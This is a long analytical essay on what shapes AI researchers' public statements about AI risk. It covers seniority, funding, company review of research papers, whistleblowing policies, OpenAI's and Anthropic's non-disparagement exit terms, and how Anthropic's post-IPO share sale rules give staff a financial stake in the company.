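Becoming famous in AI used to take a long time. Hinton started working on neural networks in 1972, published an influential paper on how to train them in 1986 and won the Turing Award for 2018. A newspaper that quotes only prizewinners will therefore quote mostly older people, even if younger researchers are just as outspoken.

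In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio says that David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, had been very concerned about the dangers of AI for a decade. Bengio did not pay much attention at the time. When he began to voice similar worries in 2023, they made the BBC's headlines, one of which described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said that.

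Krueger was worried as a student, years before the professor was, but the professor made the news. The story doesn't include how often Krueger tried to reach the public in those years. A junior researcher may be missing from the newspapers because no journalist called, or because he preferred to work on his thesis.

To find out which is more common, one could compare the people newspapers quote with those who post on blogs and social media, where nobody needs an editor's permission. If junior researchers were common online but rare in newspapers, journalists' choices would explain much of the pattern. Hundreds of people without senior titles signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, which shows that some junior staff will take a position when they don't have to be famous to do so.

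Fame can explain who is heard, but not what they say. LeCun, who has left Meta, won the same prize as Hinton and Bengio for related work, and journalists quote him often, but he thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

### Age and beliefs

Senior researchers may speak more because they worry more. If so, the worry could come from experience, though critics might say that older scientists have lost touch with the systems they are warning about.

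Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of changing their minds are hard to reconcile with the critic's version. Hinton was still doing research at Google when PaLM, one of the company's language models, explained to him why a joke was funny, an ability he had long treated as a test of real understanding. Around the same time, he was trying to run language models on analog hardware to save energy. That work convinced him that digital systems have a huge advantage over brains, because many copies of one model can learn different things and share what they learn. Bengio had spent more than two years on a new way to train large neural networks that might improve their deliberate reasoning, and this work helped persuade him that human-level AI could be close.

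Age is also a poor explanation for how quickly Hinton changed his mind. In 2021 he thought a robot takeover was very far off, but only two years later he began warning about it.

Bengio's essay gives a reason to expect senior researchers to worry less. He writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to "something that could be greatly destructive", so scientists may settle for reassuring arguments. A professor with forty years of publications has more reason to be defensive than a student who could still change subject. If Bengio is right, he and Hinton may be unusual among scientists of their generation, many of whom may have stayed reassured.

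Anonymous surveys that record career stage could help show whether senior researchers speak more because they are more worried. If they are also more worried in private, a difference in beliefs explains at least some of the difference in public. If worry is about equal across career stages, the gap must come from willingness to speak, permission or journalists' choices. The AI researcher Samuel Marks has said that senior staff are more concerned, and senior staff at AI companies are familiar with current systems.

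Several of these causes came together for Hinton within a few months. He became alarmed about AI just as he was ready to retire, could afford to, and was famous enough for his resignation to make international news. His example shows that a person in that position can speak freely, but not which part of the position mattered most.

### What professors still depend on

A university post does not always make a researcher independent of AI companies. For ten years, Hinton split his time equally between Google and a professorship at the University of Toronto. Readers who saw only his academic title might have taken him for an independent scientist, yet he was censoring himself for Google's sake. People with joint posts like his are hard to classify in any count that sorts speakers into "academia" and "industry".

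Company grants create a looser tie. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of research. They found that more than half of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company at some point. This figure counts professors who have ever received such money, so it isn't comparable to the much lower estimate that industry funded 9% of AI papers in 2022. A professor who took one company grant ten years ago counts as funded even if industry funded none of her recent papers.

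A company that dislikes a professor's opinions can give next year's grant to a different lab without having to get her dismissed, and no faculty committee will hold a hearing about it. She keeps her post and salary but may have to take on fewer students. Companies turn down many applications for ordinary reasons, so she may never learn whether a newspaper article she wrote affected the decision.

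AI researchers also faced a dominant funder in the 1980s, when the US Defense Department paid for most American AI research. Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to military uses of AI and did not want to take the Pentagon's money, which was one of his reasons for moving to Canada. He was free to act on his principles, but doing so meant leaving the country. A colleague with a mortgage and children at school might have kept the grant and said nothing.

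Computing time may matter as much as money. Training or closely studying a very large model takes more hardware than most university departments own, so a professor may need a company to donate computing time or give her access to its systems. If she wants to test whether a new chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company her results might embarrass may also be the only one able to give her the access she needs.

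A tenured professor may also worry about her students, whom tenure does not protect. Most new North American AI PhDs go to industry, so she may fear that if she criticizes a large company, its recruiters will hold it against her lab. How often professors soften their criticism for this reason is unknown, and some companies might be glad to hire from a critical lab.

As with company contracts, these ties should matter less when a professor talks about extinction than when she criticises a named product.

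### Junior researchers

Early-career researchers depend on fewer people, so each of those people can have more power over them. For example, Hinton did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the early 1970s on neural networks, which almost everyone around him thought were a waste of time. His adviser, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, thought so too, and many of his meetings with Hinton turned into shouting matches. Hinton kept promising to switch to the accepted approach if he got no results within six months, and then kept asking for another six.

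Hinton thinks he kept his place as a student only because his father and Longuet-Higgins were both Fellows of the Royal Society, and it would have been embarrassing for Longuet-Higgins to get rid of a fellow member's son. Their dispute was about how to build AI, not whether it was dangerous. But a student with an unpopular view about risk also needs an adviser's signature and letters of recommendation, and few have a family connection like Hinton's to protect them.

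Fear for their reputations can also keep researchers quiet, even when no one threatens them. Bengio told University Affairs that before the pause letter, many people were worried about AI but kept quiet "for fear of being judged". He estimated, half joking, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to extinction risk had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5% by late 2023, and thought that most still felt uneasy about the question. If he is right about the earlier silence, some of the change that year came from people saying what they already thought.

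Krueger's career is a partial counterexample. He held unfashionable views about risk as a master's student and still went on to a PhD with one of Bengio's colleagues. Bengio, his master's supervisor, took little interest in the subject but didn't punish anyone for raising it. Students with less tolerant advisers may have learned to keep such views to themselves, and accounts of the period are unlikely to include those students.

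### Who pays independent researchers

Independent researchers don't work for a company or a university department, but they still need funding. Much of the money for work on extreme risks from AI comes from a few wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy), the largest grant-maker in the field, funds this work because it thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk has backed the Future of Life Institute and signed its pause letter.

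An independent researcher may therefore feel the opposite pressure from a company scientist. If she spends two years on a grant studying how AI might escape human control and comes to think the danger is small, publishing this may please nobody likely to fund her next project. She could also find it hard to move to other subjects, such as biased hiring software, if her funder cares mainly about extinction.

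Funders may choose researchers who already agree with them, rather than change what researchers write. A donor who fears extinction, for example, might look for researchers who share that fear. Krueger's history gives this some support. He became worried when, according to Bengio, extinction risk was not a subject in machine learning at all, so he is very unlikely to have adopted the idea to get grants. Companies, too, may fund professors who were already friendly to them.

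Researchers could test whether funding affects what people say about risk by comparing their statements before and after their first grant. If they were equally worried in both periods, the funder probably selected them for their views. If they became more worried after the grant, or less worried once the money ran out, the funding may have influenced them. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would make a useful comparison group, since they probably started with similar views to those who narrowly won one.

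A funder can affect what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. One researcher may get a salary to write and speak about AI risk full time, while another, equally sincere, has to do it after a day's work on something else. The first will probably publish more and appear on more podcasts, and listeners may come to think her view is the more common one.

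## What do AI companies allow their researchers to say and publish?

Frontier AI companies use confidentiality agreements, reviews of research papers and rules about talking to the press to control what their researchers tell the public. These controls have legitimate uses, but a company can also use them to withhold a finding because it is embarrassing.

### Interviews and personal posts

Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. An OpenAI researcher who posted this herself would probably break her confidentiality agreement. A vaguer post, saying that AI companies test their models too hastily, would be safer for her but less useful to the public, because journalists would have nothing specific to check.

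OpenAI's (2026) policy for staff who want to raise concerns lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Staff may report a concern to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's attorney general, without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. It makes no such promise to staff who go to a newspaper. An employee could therefore tell a congressional committee about the nine days of testing, but would break company rules by telling the public.

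In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, the law may also protect staff who go to the media, but only in limited circumstances. They might qualify, for example, if they have already reported the problem and seen no proper action within the legal deadline, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An engineer who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe in ten years might struggle to meet either condition.

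OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and gives US national security as a reason. In 2024, former employee Jacob Hilton said that OpenAI used to threaten staff in their contracts with losing even their vested shares if it dismissed them for breaching confidentiality, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

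Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain have a non-disparagement clause that bars them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In autumn 2026 Google said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave and had removed the post-employment restriction for new hires. Neither change covers criticism by current employees.

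British law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as one about a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher who only thinks her managers are reckless may have nothing to disclose that the law protects. One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway.

Google seems to tolerate more criticism inside the company than outside it. Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where an executive replied. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two employees also spoke to the *Washington Post*, but only anonymously, because they feared action from the company. Google told the newspaper that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

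OpenAI's policy does not specify when researchers may give interviews or what they may post in a personal capacity. Companies tolerate some personal statements, such as the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, but few of those comments criticised the writer's own employer.

### How a paper gets approved

Suppose a researcher at a company with a video service wants to study whether its recommendations lead viewers to conspiracy theories. Accounts from Google and DeepMind staff to reporters give a rough idea of the reviews she might face, though few papers would run into every obstacle.

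A company's review can begin before a researcher has any results. In 2020 Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). If those teams talk a researcher out of a project, there will be no draft to leak, and outsiders may never know that she considered it.

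If she goes ahead, she writes a draft and sends it for the standard review, which checks for problems such as trade secrets. Reviewers may ask her to cut details of how the recommendation system works. This is a reasonable request from a company with competitors, but the cuts make her result harder for other scientists to check.

A paper on a sensitive topic then gets a further review. The reviewers may ask the researcher to leave out the name of the service she studied or a passage on whether that service breaks the law. The paper can still report its main finding, but viewers may not realise that it applies to the service they use.

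A senior manager may also ask for a more positive tone shortly before publication. A researcher with a conference deadline that week has little time to argue and may accept changes she would have resisted a month earlier.

A researcher who finds a problem in her company's recommendation system needs final approval to publish a paper about it. In 2025, DeepMind scientists reportedly needed several approvals and had to wait six months to publish certain papers. Each extra approval gives another person the chance to delay or stop a paper. By the time her paper appears, her company may have replaced the system and can say the problem is out of date.

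If the company refuses, she can revise the paper or give up on it. She could also resign, but her confidentiality agreement would probably stop her from taking the data to a university and publishing there.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020

In 2020, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its standard research review. Three employees told Reuters that the new review began in June. An internal webpage listed dozens of sensitive topics, including China, Israel, religion, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and studies of bias in Google's own services. According to another internal page, seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

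The best evidence that Google softened a paper concerns a study of recommendation systems, which choose what people see next on services like YouTube. In correspondence that someone read to Reuters, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products.

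Reuters also saw a draft of this paper. The draft mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that recommendation systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that these systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

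For two other papers, Reuters relied mainly on unnamed people. One said that reviewers had asked for a softer description of mistakes by Google Translate. Another said that researchers studying language models had cut a passage from their paper after company reviews. The passage described how the models might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

Google still published the language-model study's main finding, that the models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the internet, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. But publication took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, according to internal correspondence.

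Google declined to comment on the Reuters story, but it may have had understandable reasons for wanting the legal passage removed. Computer scientists are not usually experts in copyright, and someone suing Google could have quoted their paper in court as an admission. The manager's request for a positive tone is harder to defend, because it had nothing to do with whether the paper was accurate or revealed a secret.

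Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over a paper became public in December 2020. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team there with Margaret Mitchell, and her paper argued that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, so the new rules may not have caused the dispute.

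Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president at Google, said that Gebru's paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. A journal referee might make the same criticism, but an academic who disagreed could submit her paper to another journal. An employee can't ask a rival company to review her paper instead when her employer objects to it.

Mitchell and three other staff researchers believed that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of the harm technology can do. Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year, and said the company was working to make its reviews less cumbersome. So Google allowed a lot of research on the subject, but the total doesn't show how many of the papers found fault with a Google product.

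### Google DeepMind's publication rules, 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo and extra approvals. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, researchers also said that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

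The main purpose was apparently to stop helping competitors. In 2017 Google researchers had published the Transformer, a design for neural networks that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current researcher told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. This kind of secrecy may even reduce the danger from AI if it slows the spread of powerful methods.

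Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If the work compared the models' safety, customers lost information that could have helped them choose between products.

But the same researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind would have published that work if it had only wanted to look better than OpenAI. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to keep attackers from exploiting the weaknesses before OpenAI could fix them. Either way, the public heard less about the faults of both companies' models.

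A six-month delay in publication matters more for some papers than for others. A mathematical result will still be true six months later, but if a team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the chatbot's users need to know at once. Even if the company quietly fixed the fault during the delay, people who had already followed the advice would not know that they should see a doctor.

The evidence for these restrictions comes from interviews, so outsiders cannot compare a draft with the published paper as Reuters did in 2020. It is also unclear how many of the delayed papers were about harm and how many about better ways to build models.

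### OpenAI's economists, 2025

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to people who described it to Wired. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises their account.

Four sources told Wired that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in frustration. Some people who spoke anonymously also thought the company had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harm, such as lost jobs. They thought it preferred good news, like a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

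Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in an internal Slack message that Wired saw. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects and publish research on them, but should also "build solutions", because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, and people expected it "to take agency for the outcomes" (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*).

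OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits.

The headline of Landymore's article is stronger than the evidence in it. Neither his account nor eWeek's identifies a finding that OpenAI hid or a paper it blocked. As the sources describe it, Cunningham's complaint was about the purpose of the team's work. The team could have moved towards advocacy without anyone rejecting a paper, for instance if managers approved a study of time saved by office workers but never got round to one on layoffs.

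Kwon could reasonably expect a company that may put people out of work to do more than measure how many lose their jobs. But if his message means that managers want a solution before they will publish a problem, researchers will struggle to publish on problems their company cannot solve. For example, an OpenAI economist might find that call centres have stopped hiring school leavers, but have no remedy to offer. Dean's objection to Gebru's paper in 2020 was similar, since he also wanted more attention to efforts to reduce the harm.

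Trade secrets and security are weaker reasons to withhold research on jobs than to withhold a paper on how to train a model. OpenAI might reasonably want to keep customer data private, but it could usually publish the overall result without that data.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for highly capable AI, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He also left because he wanted more time for issues that affect the whole industry, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

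Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns that AI could automate much white-collar work. An economist at the company might therefore find it easier to publish bad news about jobs than a study which found that he was exaggerating.

### Which written policies are public?

AI companies' published rules mostly cover whistleblowing, which means reporting misconduct or danger. They show which concerns a company promises to hear and whom it promises to protect, but they are a poor guide to how it reviews papers or handles interview requests.

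OpenAI has published more about how its staff can raise concerns than the other companies compared in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports company insiders. At that point, Anthropic had published a policy only for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need as they become more capable. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies for raising concerns, though all three have disclosed that they have one, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

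xAI gave a reason in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It said that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. Google has described its rules in general terms, telling the BBC that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation, as Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports.

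| Company | Is the whistleblowing policy public? | What outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Covers misconduct and AI safety, protects reports to authorities and treats media leaks as misconduct |
| Anthropic | In part | The published policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google says it has channels for concerns and bans retaliation |
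| Meta | No | The company has disclosed that a policy exists |
| xAI | No | The company says the policy applies only to its employees |

The table combines information from July 2025 to October 2026, so companies may have published more since. New laws are pushing them to publish more. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, both require protections for whistleblowers.

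OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after revelations about the non-disparagement terms in its exit contracts. In that version, the company promised not to retaliate even if a concern turned out to be unsubstantiated (OpenAI, 2024). The longer January 2026 version protects anyone who reasonably believes something is wrong, but excludes people who knowingly make false reports. It also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as a model that gives harmful answers or a launch without enough testing.

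When an employee raises a safety concern under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior managers or a board committee, or conclude that the company has already considered the issue properly. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every concern to their satisfaction and that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

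No company could reopen every decision that one of its engineers disliked, but the policy gives little protection to an employee who loses an argument inside the company and then makes it in public. AIWI adds that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding beyond what the law already requires. How OpenAI applies the policy matters more than its wording, and its dismissal of three researchers in 2026 is better evidence of how it does so.

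AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at several frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and does not report how many people it interviewed, so the interviews show that some staff do not know their company's rules, but not how common this is.

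There is very little reliable evidence about the rules at Chinese AI companies. Zhipu AI, a language model developer in Beijing, took part in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey but declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing. It may have had no policy, or one it did not want to discuss with a foreign organisation.

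## How do shares and exit contracts affect what employees say?

An AI researcher may have signed a contract that punishes her for criticising her employer. Even if she hasn't, she may own a million dollars' worth of the company's shares and not want their price to fall. A company can drop the contract terms, as OpenAI did in 2024, but its staff will still own the shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

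In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

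OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some employees were upset by the link between non-disparagement and their shares (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

Vox later described company documents that let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff turned their holdings into cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee excluded from those sales might have held equity worth millions of dollars and been unable to sell any of it.

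In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days. That would give a researcher little time to find a lawyer, understand a long contract and choose between her savings and her right to criticise OpenAI.

Former employees who signed the agreement could not mention it, which made any former employee's silence harder for the public to interpret. If a safety researcher resigned and said only that she was grateful for her time at OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether she was satisfied or had signed away her right to complain.

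### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* later put its value at about $1.7 million.

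Kokotajlo had not signed the agreement, so he could tell people that he had turned it down. Colleagues who had signed were forbidden to disclose it. A contract like this is therefore most likely to become public through the few people willing to lose money by refusing it, and it can stay secret for years if everyone signs.

His case shows that the threat did not silence everyone, but we can learn little from it about how many people the threat did silence. Some of those who signed may have had no criticism to make. Others may have wanted to speak but had children to support, or doubted that anything they said would change the company.

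The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the documents, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed.

A few days later Vox reported that Altman had signed company documents containing the powers to take equity back. Chief executives sign many long documents, so he may not have read the relevant clauses, but having signed them makes his ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but departing employees had no way of knowing that it wouldn't.

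On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity. According to Bloomberg, the company also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress it had caused.

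OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mutual clauses are probably more common when senior people negotiate their own exit terms, so those still bound may include some who know a great deal about how OpenAI makes decisions.

Under the terms OpenAI announced in 2024, an ordinary employee who leaves can criticize the company and keep her vested shares. She still cannot reveal its secrets, and she could agree to a new non-disparagement clause in a legal settlement.

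### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement terms in their exit contracts, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the AI risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

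The signatories wanted AI companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to block criticism about risk, and to stop withholding vested pay to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They accepted that companies had to protect their trade secrets, but asked them not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

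OpenAI has since met only some of these demands. Under its 2026 policy on raising concerns, an engineer who tries every internal channel and then goes to a newspaper has no more protection than one who goes straight to the newspaper.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, as did two former employees. Kokotajlo and several other former employees gave their names, and so did Neel Nanda, who then worked at Google DeepMind.

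OpenAI had just promised not to touch vested equity, so the four anonymous current employees were probably worried about something else, unless they did not believe the promise. They could still have lost their jobs and unvested shares, or fallen out with their managers. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their anonymity suggests that removing one clause did not make criticism feel safe. In July 2026, when OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, hundreds of its staff signed that letter by name.

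### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but apparently without threatening vested shares. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included such terms in severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June.

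McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could reveal them.

A critic whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* rejects this account, alleging that Anthropic concealed the clauses and backed down only after the public criticism of OpenAI. Former employees cited in the post say their agreements explicitly required secrecy, so the terms could not have been merely unclear.

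The timing gives the critic some support, since Anthropic started removing the terms within weeks of the OpenAI story. But the company could have acted both because of bad publicity and because it had decided the clauses were wrong. Refusing the terms also carried a smaller penalty at Anthropic, where an employee would lose severance pay, usually worth some months of salary. At OpenAI, she risked losing all the shares she had earned.

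Anthropic has said since 2024 that its standard agreements no longer contain non-disparagement terms and that it will not use old ones to stop people raising safety concerns. That promise may not cover a former employee who signed an old agreement and wants to criticise something else, such as how the company treats its staff. Google DeepMind did not make its more limited promise about its lifetime clause until 2026.

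### When Anthropic's staff can sell their shares

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Employees could now see every day what their shares were worth, but they could not sell most of them. Companies usually make insiders agree to a lock-up, a period after an IPO when they may not sell, because many shares sold at once would push the price down.

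According to Mint, Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. After that, most of them must sell through a pre-arranged plan under US rule 10b5-1. The employee agrees in writing how many shares to sell, at what price and on what date, and cannot change those terms in response to later news.

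US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan to sell shares and the first sale, but Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results. If a window opened in early May, an employee could not sell under a new plan until early July.

Preset stock sale plans normally apply to top executives and some finance and legal staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Anthropic extended them to ordinary employees to reduce the risk of insider trading, which means using a company's secrets to profit from its shares.

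The prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, supports the 10% figure. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff, consultants, officers and non-founding directors could sell 315 million shares on the first day. If that was 10% of their holdings, they owned about 3.15 billion shares in total.

The 35% figure is harder to confirm because accounts of the prospectus give the later releases as numbers of shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, holders of all kinds may sell 1.7 billion shares after the annual results for 2026, the first due after the listing. Thirty-five per cent of 3.15 billion is about 1.1 billion, which would fit within that total.

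Some staff may be able to sell sooner than Mint suggests. The lock-up also allows early releases on four dates between mid-December and early February, and Financial Express includes employees among the holders covered. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the December release as being for small investors who own less than 0.5% of the company, and nearly every employee owns less than that.

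Suppose that an engineer owned 20,000 vested shares when Anthropic listed. At $83 each they were worth $1.66 million. Under the rules as Mint describes them, she could sell in these stages:

| When she can sell | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 2,000 | $166,000 |
| After the first quarterly results | 7,000 | $581,000 |
| Later, through pre-arranged plans | 11,000 | $913,000 |
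| Total | 20,000 | $1,660,000 |

If she sold everything she could on the first day, she would still have 90% of her shares. More than half of her original holding could be sold only later, through pre-arranged plans, so she would have a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation until at least mid-2027.

The rules also make it harder for her to sell her shares before speaking. Without them, an engineer who had decided to criticise Anthropic in public could sell in the next trading window, provided she was not using inside information, and then give her interview. Under a plan, she has to choose the sale date months ahead, perhaps before she knows she will have anything to criticise.

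### What could a public remark cost her?

After selling 2,000 shares, the engineer has 18,000 left, worth about $1.49 million at the offer price. Giving an interview would cost her about $15,000 if it lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, or about $150 if it lowered the price by 0.01%.

The smaller figure is probably more accurate for most interviews. The share price moves a great deal for reasons unrelated to any employee. It closed at roughly $97 on the first day, about 17% above the offer price, and fell to $88.30 the next day as investors worried about insider selling and a weak market. That fall cut the value of the engineer's 18,000 shares by about $160,000.

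Investors had already heard Anthropic's staff describe the dangers of AI. In September 2026, two months before the listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left before his shares vested, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports.

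Anthropic still sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and investors wanted several times as many shares as were available. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings, but they did not ruin the sale. Some investors may have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the company's products would become.

A remark about a particular product is more likely to move the share price. If the engineer revealed that Anthropic would have to delay its next model by six months because of a serious fault, investors would learn something new about the company's future income. Share ownership, like contracts, therefore discourages statements about particular products more than general talk of extinction.

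Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A 1% fall in the share price would cost them about $2.3 billion together. An engineer who does not care about losing $15,000 herself may still not want her colleagues to blame her for their losses.

Losing her job would probably cost her much more than a fall in the share price. Suppose Anthropic has promised her another 20,000 shares, which will vest over the next few years. If it dismissed her over the interview, she would lose shares worth $1.66 million at the offer price. That is more than she could lose on her remaining 18,000 vested shares if Anthropic went bankrupt.

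The value of the shares an individual employee already owns gives her a fairly weak reason to keep quiet. The shares she has yet to earn are a stronger reason, and they had the same effect before the listing.

### Does cashing in make people freer to speak?

An employee who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to be dismissed. If money keeps people quiet, a stock market listing should eventually make some of them more outspoken, much as a pension protects a retired professor.

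Many Anthropic employees may already be in this position. The $232 billion averages nearly $44 million per employee, far more than the engineer in the example has. Someone with that average holding could have sold more than $4 million of shares on the first day. But a few early employees with very large holdings probably pull the average up, and most people will have less.

Some staff could also sell shares before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who received the full $2 million could probably have gone years without another job.

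When Anthropic employees had another chance to sell shares in early 2026, many chose to hold them until the IPO. Investors therefore could not buy as many as they wanted, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Selling would have made these employees less dependent on Anthropic's share price. They may have been confident in the company, or simply hoped for a higher price.

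Most of Anthropic's staff are also too new to have earned much of their equity. The company had just over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 buyback and has about 5,300 now. A newcomer whose shares vest over four years, as is common in the industry, will have received less than half of them by the end of 2026. Early employees can best afford to be dismissed, but they are often senior and may also feel the most loyal to the company they helped build.

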